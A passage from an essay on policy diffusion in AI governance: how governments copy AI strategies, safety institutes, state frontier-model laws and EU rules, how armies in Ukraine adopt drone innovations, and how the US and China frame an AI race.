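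As with firms, similarity alone doesn't prove copying. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (2026) notes that some governments' public lists of their AI systems may look alike partly because there are few standard terms for describing AI. How similar governments appear also depends on which documents are compared. Spill's *How countries write their AI futures* puts the United States in a growth-oriented group because of its 2025 action plan, but notes that the government's March 2026 legislative recommendations would put it in a different group.

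Africa offers better evidence of copying. African governments' AI strategies closely match the African Union's, and Faveri and Bhasin suggest that countries with little AI expertise used it as a blueprint. The Union's strategy dates only from 2024, so it may also have borrowed from members' earlier strategies. In Singh's results, the World Bank's approach resembles that of many developing countries, and the Bank now offers officials a handbook, *Devising a Strategic Approach to Artificial Intelligence*. Meyer and colleagues expected their imaginary island to acquire its ministries in much the same way.

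### From "safety" to "security"

AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models for dangerous abilities, spread faster than most public institutions. Britain and the United States announced theirs within days of each other in November 2023, around the time of a summit at Bletchley Park in England. Japan followed in February 2024 and Singapore in May. Canada opened one in November 2024 with CA$50 million for five years, according to Wikipedia's *Artificial intelligence safety institute*.

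That month, governments set up an international network of institutes. France and Australia joined before they had institutes of their own. France created its institute two months later by linking existing bodies, without founding a new agency, and Australia announced its own in November 2025. Governments that faced very different dangers adopted the same form within a short time, some of them soon after joining an organization that promoted it, as one would expect if they copied the form to gain acceptance.

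Learning probably contributed too, since officials who can test a model themselves need not rely on its developer's claims about what it can do. But the institutes' funding differed greatly. Britain's began with £100 million, while Canada's had CA$10 million a year.

Britain and the United States then dropped "safety" from the names of their AI institutes. In February 2025 Britain's became the AI Security Institute, a change that BABL AI's *International AI Safety Coalition Renames Itself to Emphasize AI Evaluation Science* links to a sharper focus on national security. In June the US institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Atlantic Council connects this change to a wider shift in 2025 away from existential risk and toward investment and adoption. In December the network also dropped the word, as MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without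 ‘safety’* (2025) reports, and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

Rivalry had more influence on the American body's new purpose. The Commerce Department told it to assess foreign AI systems and guard American companies against burdensome foreign rules, and in September 2025 it published a critical evaluation of DeepSeek's models. Yet both institutes kept testing whether models could help with hacking and biological weapons. Meyer and Rowan would call this decoupling, because the names changed to suit the politics of the time while much of the work continued. Australia chose the name "AI Safety Institute" after both renamings, which also shows that not every government was following the latest trend.

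### Borrowed laws

Laws are easier to trace because legislators reuse definitions and numbers. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. California legislators used the same number in a bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. They used it again in SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, after President Trump had revoked Biden's order.

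California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier AI models with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York's legislature had passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025, which applied to developers that had spent $100 million on computing. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after legislators agreed to model much of it on SB 53 and adopt the $500 million revenue threshold. New York still gave developers only 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with California's usual 15 days.

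Hochul said the law would create a common benchmark with California. Matching rules make compliance cheaper for companies that operate in both states and weaken the argument that Congress must replace a patchwork of state laws. New York therefore had good reasons to copy California before anyone knew whether SB 53 worked. As with railway gauge, much of the benefit came from sharing a standard.

Legislators can copy a definition from another state's bill but use it for a different purpose. New York's original bill defined "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, and barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of it. An Illinois bill that OpenAI supported in 2026 used similar thresholds to protect developers from liability for such harm if they had published safety reports and hadn't caused it intentionally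 or recklessly. Someone who counted shared phrases would wrongly record this as New York's approach spreading.

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, places extra duties on "high-risk" uses such as screening job applicants. The EU can fine a company that breaks these rules up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide revenue. South Korea's law, which took effect in January 2026, has a similar category of "high-impact" AI, but its maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000. Korea's government wants the country to become one of the world's top three AI powers, which may explain why it adopted the category with much weaker penalties.

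The EU then postponed its own duties for high-risk AI. Under an amendment that took effect in July 2026, most of them will apply from December 2027 instead of August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2028 instead of August 2027. Arguments about competitiveness contributed to the delay. In 2024 a report by Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, warned that Europe was falling behind the United States and China and that its technology rules were partly to blame. In July 2025 executives of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause.

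But the technical standards that companies needed to comply were also late, and the European Commission had first proposed tying the new dates to their completion. The amendment also bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. So fear of losing business helped delay one set of safeguards while the EU added others. We will learn more about how strong that fear is if the standards are ready in 2027 and governments ask for another delay.

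### What the armies in Ukraine copy

Both armies in Ukraine jam the radio links between drones and their pilots. UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* identifies this jamming as one of the main reasons for making drones more autonomous. A drone with an onboard computer can keep following a target after losing contact with its pilot. According to NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026), dozens of Ukrainian units use the Lupynis-10-TFL-1, a drone in which AI takes control for the last 500 meters. Russia also uses AI-enabled drones.

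Both armies faced jamming, so they may have turned to AI guidance independently. The origins of some of their other innovations are clearer.

| Innovation | Earlier user | Later user | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drones controlled through a fiber-optic cable, which radio jamming can't affect | Russia, spring 2024 | Ukraine, on a large scale by spring 2025 | One year |
| A separate branch of the armed forces for drones | Ukraine, June 2024 | Russia, November 2025 | 17 months |
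| Cheap long-range attack drones of the Iranian Shahed type | Russia, September 2022 | United States, December 2025 | Three years |

The two armies can examine each other's wrecked drones, and they lose lives and territory if they fail, so they have the means and a reason to copy. They also get frequent feedback. Suppose drones with AI guidance hit their targets 50% of the time and others 40%. After about 80 flights of each kind, a unit has a 90% chance of picking the better kind from their hit records. It could do that in weeks, whereas the observer comparing whole armies in the earlier example needed 17 wars. But the answer may soon be out of date, because the enemy changes its jamming.

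Independent evidence of how much AI guidance helps is scarce. Yaroslav Azhnyuk told NPR that AI could make a force 10,000 times more effective, but he has a financial interest in the claim because his company makes the Lupynis drone. Ukraine's defense ministry wants every front-line drone to have machine vision and AI, according to Fakti.bg's *Modern warfare! The Ukrainian army seeks to use drones*. That target could lead units to buy guidance systems that don't help them.

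The data behind the drones may be harder to copy than the drones. Ukraine lets more than 100 companies train their systems on battlefield data. *«Украина лидирует в гонке с ИИ»* ("Ukraine leads in the AI race"), on the Russian military news site VPK.name, says Russia has no comparable cloud storage, whereas Ukraine can use Western computing power. Russia may therefore know what Ukraine is doing but lack the means to match it, as Horowitz's theory would predict.

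Other armies are learning from the war without the pressure of fighting it. The American drone in the table is modeled on the Shahed. *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used* (Hale, 2026) reports that the company Enabled Intelligence will train drone AI on 500,000 hours of footage from the war. Exercises can partly make up for the lack of combat. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that in a 2025 exercise in Estonia, about ten Ukrainians playing the enemy knocked out 17 armored vehicles in simulated attacks in half a day. Still, armies that copy Ukraine may prepare for a slow-moving front where neither side controls the air, and their next war may be different.

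The war also provides the best evidence so far that competition reduces human control. An expert interviewed by UNN expects drones to need human operators for some time, partly because an error on a long flight could endanger friendly troops or civilians. But *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* (Teslova, 2026) describes drones that Ukraine can send toward an area more than 100 miles away, where AI finds the targets. A commander who insisted that a person approve each target could not use such a drone once jamming had cut its link. The armies are copying each other under a real threat, and persuading one to stop would do little unless the other stopped too.

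### The United States and China

American and Chinese leaders also describe AI as a contest, but their countries are not at war with each other. The Trump administration titled its July 2025 action plan *Winning the Race*, and a 2017 Chinese plan aimed to make China the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030. *Great power competition for global leadership in artificial intelligence (AI)* (Landwehr-Matlé, Oppermann and Lambach, 2026) examines how the United States, China and the EU describe AI in 81 official documents published between 2016 and mid-2023. It identifies the pursuit of status as a possible driver of the competition, alongside economic and military interests. That seems plausible, but governments write public strategies partly to impress people, so these documents may exaggerate the importance of prestige and leave out military fears.

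The danger of coming second depends on the kind of race. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) says that American national security circles imagine a sprint to build artificial general intelligence first, and argues for preparing instead for a marathon in which countries compete to spread AI through their economies. Losing a sprint might be irreversible, but a country that falls behind in a marathon can still copy the leader.

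American policy has been more consistent with a long contest. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since 2022, but in December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chip to China in return for a quarter of the revenue. A government that expected to lose its independence to Chinese AI within a few years would be very unlikely to make that deal. Some officials argued that sales would keep China dependent on American technology, which is also a strategy for a long contest. China discouraged its companies from buying the chips.

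The two governments have also been talking. In 2024 Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Jack Shanahan, a retired American general, says in KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026) that only years of quiet, informal talks between experts made this possible. Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to start official talks on AI, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. By mid-September the United States was threatening sanctions and accusing Chinese companies of distilling American models. Slashdot's *China and the US Say They've Agreed to Start Talks About AI* (2026) reports that later that month the two governments still agreed to hold the next round of talks in November and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

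*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (Sputnik, 2026) reported that in November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. But on November 17, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that officials still hadn't said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning.

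The talks show that fierce rivals can agree on something, but not yet that either would accept a limit on its own AI development, because a warning channel doesn't require either side to give up its competitive position. Just Security found that the action plans both governments published in July 2025 had much in common, including the aim of managing AI's risks without constraining its development.

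### What governments fear losing

Officials who warn about losing an AI race may mean losing rank, revenue or independence. American and Chinese leaders talk most about rank. Only one country can be first, so each one's gain in rank is the other's loss, and an agreement that leaves their ranking unchanged is easier to reach than one that might alter it. The country in second place may lose influence over global technical standards, and perhaps some military advantage, but not its independence.

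Revenue, which a country can gain from AI without outranking others, matters more in the arguments over European law and in the plans of smaller countries. New Zealand was the last member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, to publish an AI strategy. CDO Magazine's *New Zealand Unveils First National AI Strategy to Accelerate Responsible Adoption* (2025) reports that the country's government wants to attract businesses that use and test AI and doesn't plan to compete in building the largest models.

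Some governments also say they are protecting their "sovereignty" when they mean that they depend on foreign chips, models or data centers. This dependence can be a serious weakness. Sarah Beran, a former American diplomat, told KPBS that fear of "chokepoints" makes AI one of the hardest subjects for Washington and Beijing to discuss. But having to accept a supplier's terms does not eliminate a country.

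Ukraine is in danger of being eliminated as a state. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* describes the country's dilemma as balancing survival, autonomy and ethics. But a lack of AI was not the reason Russia invaded, and Ukraine has responded to the invasion by changing how it fights.
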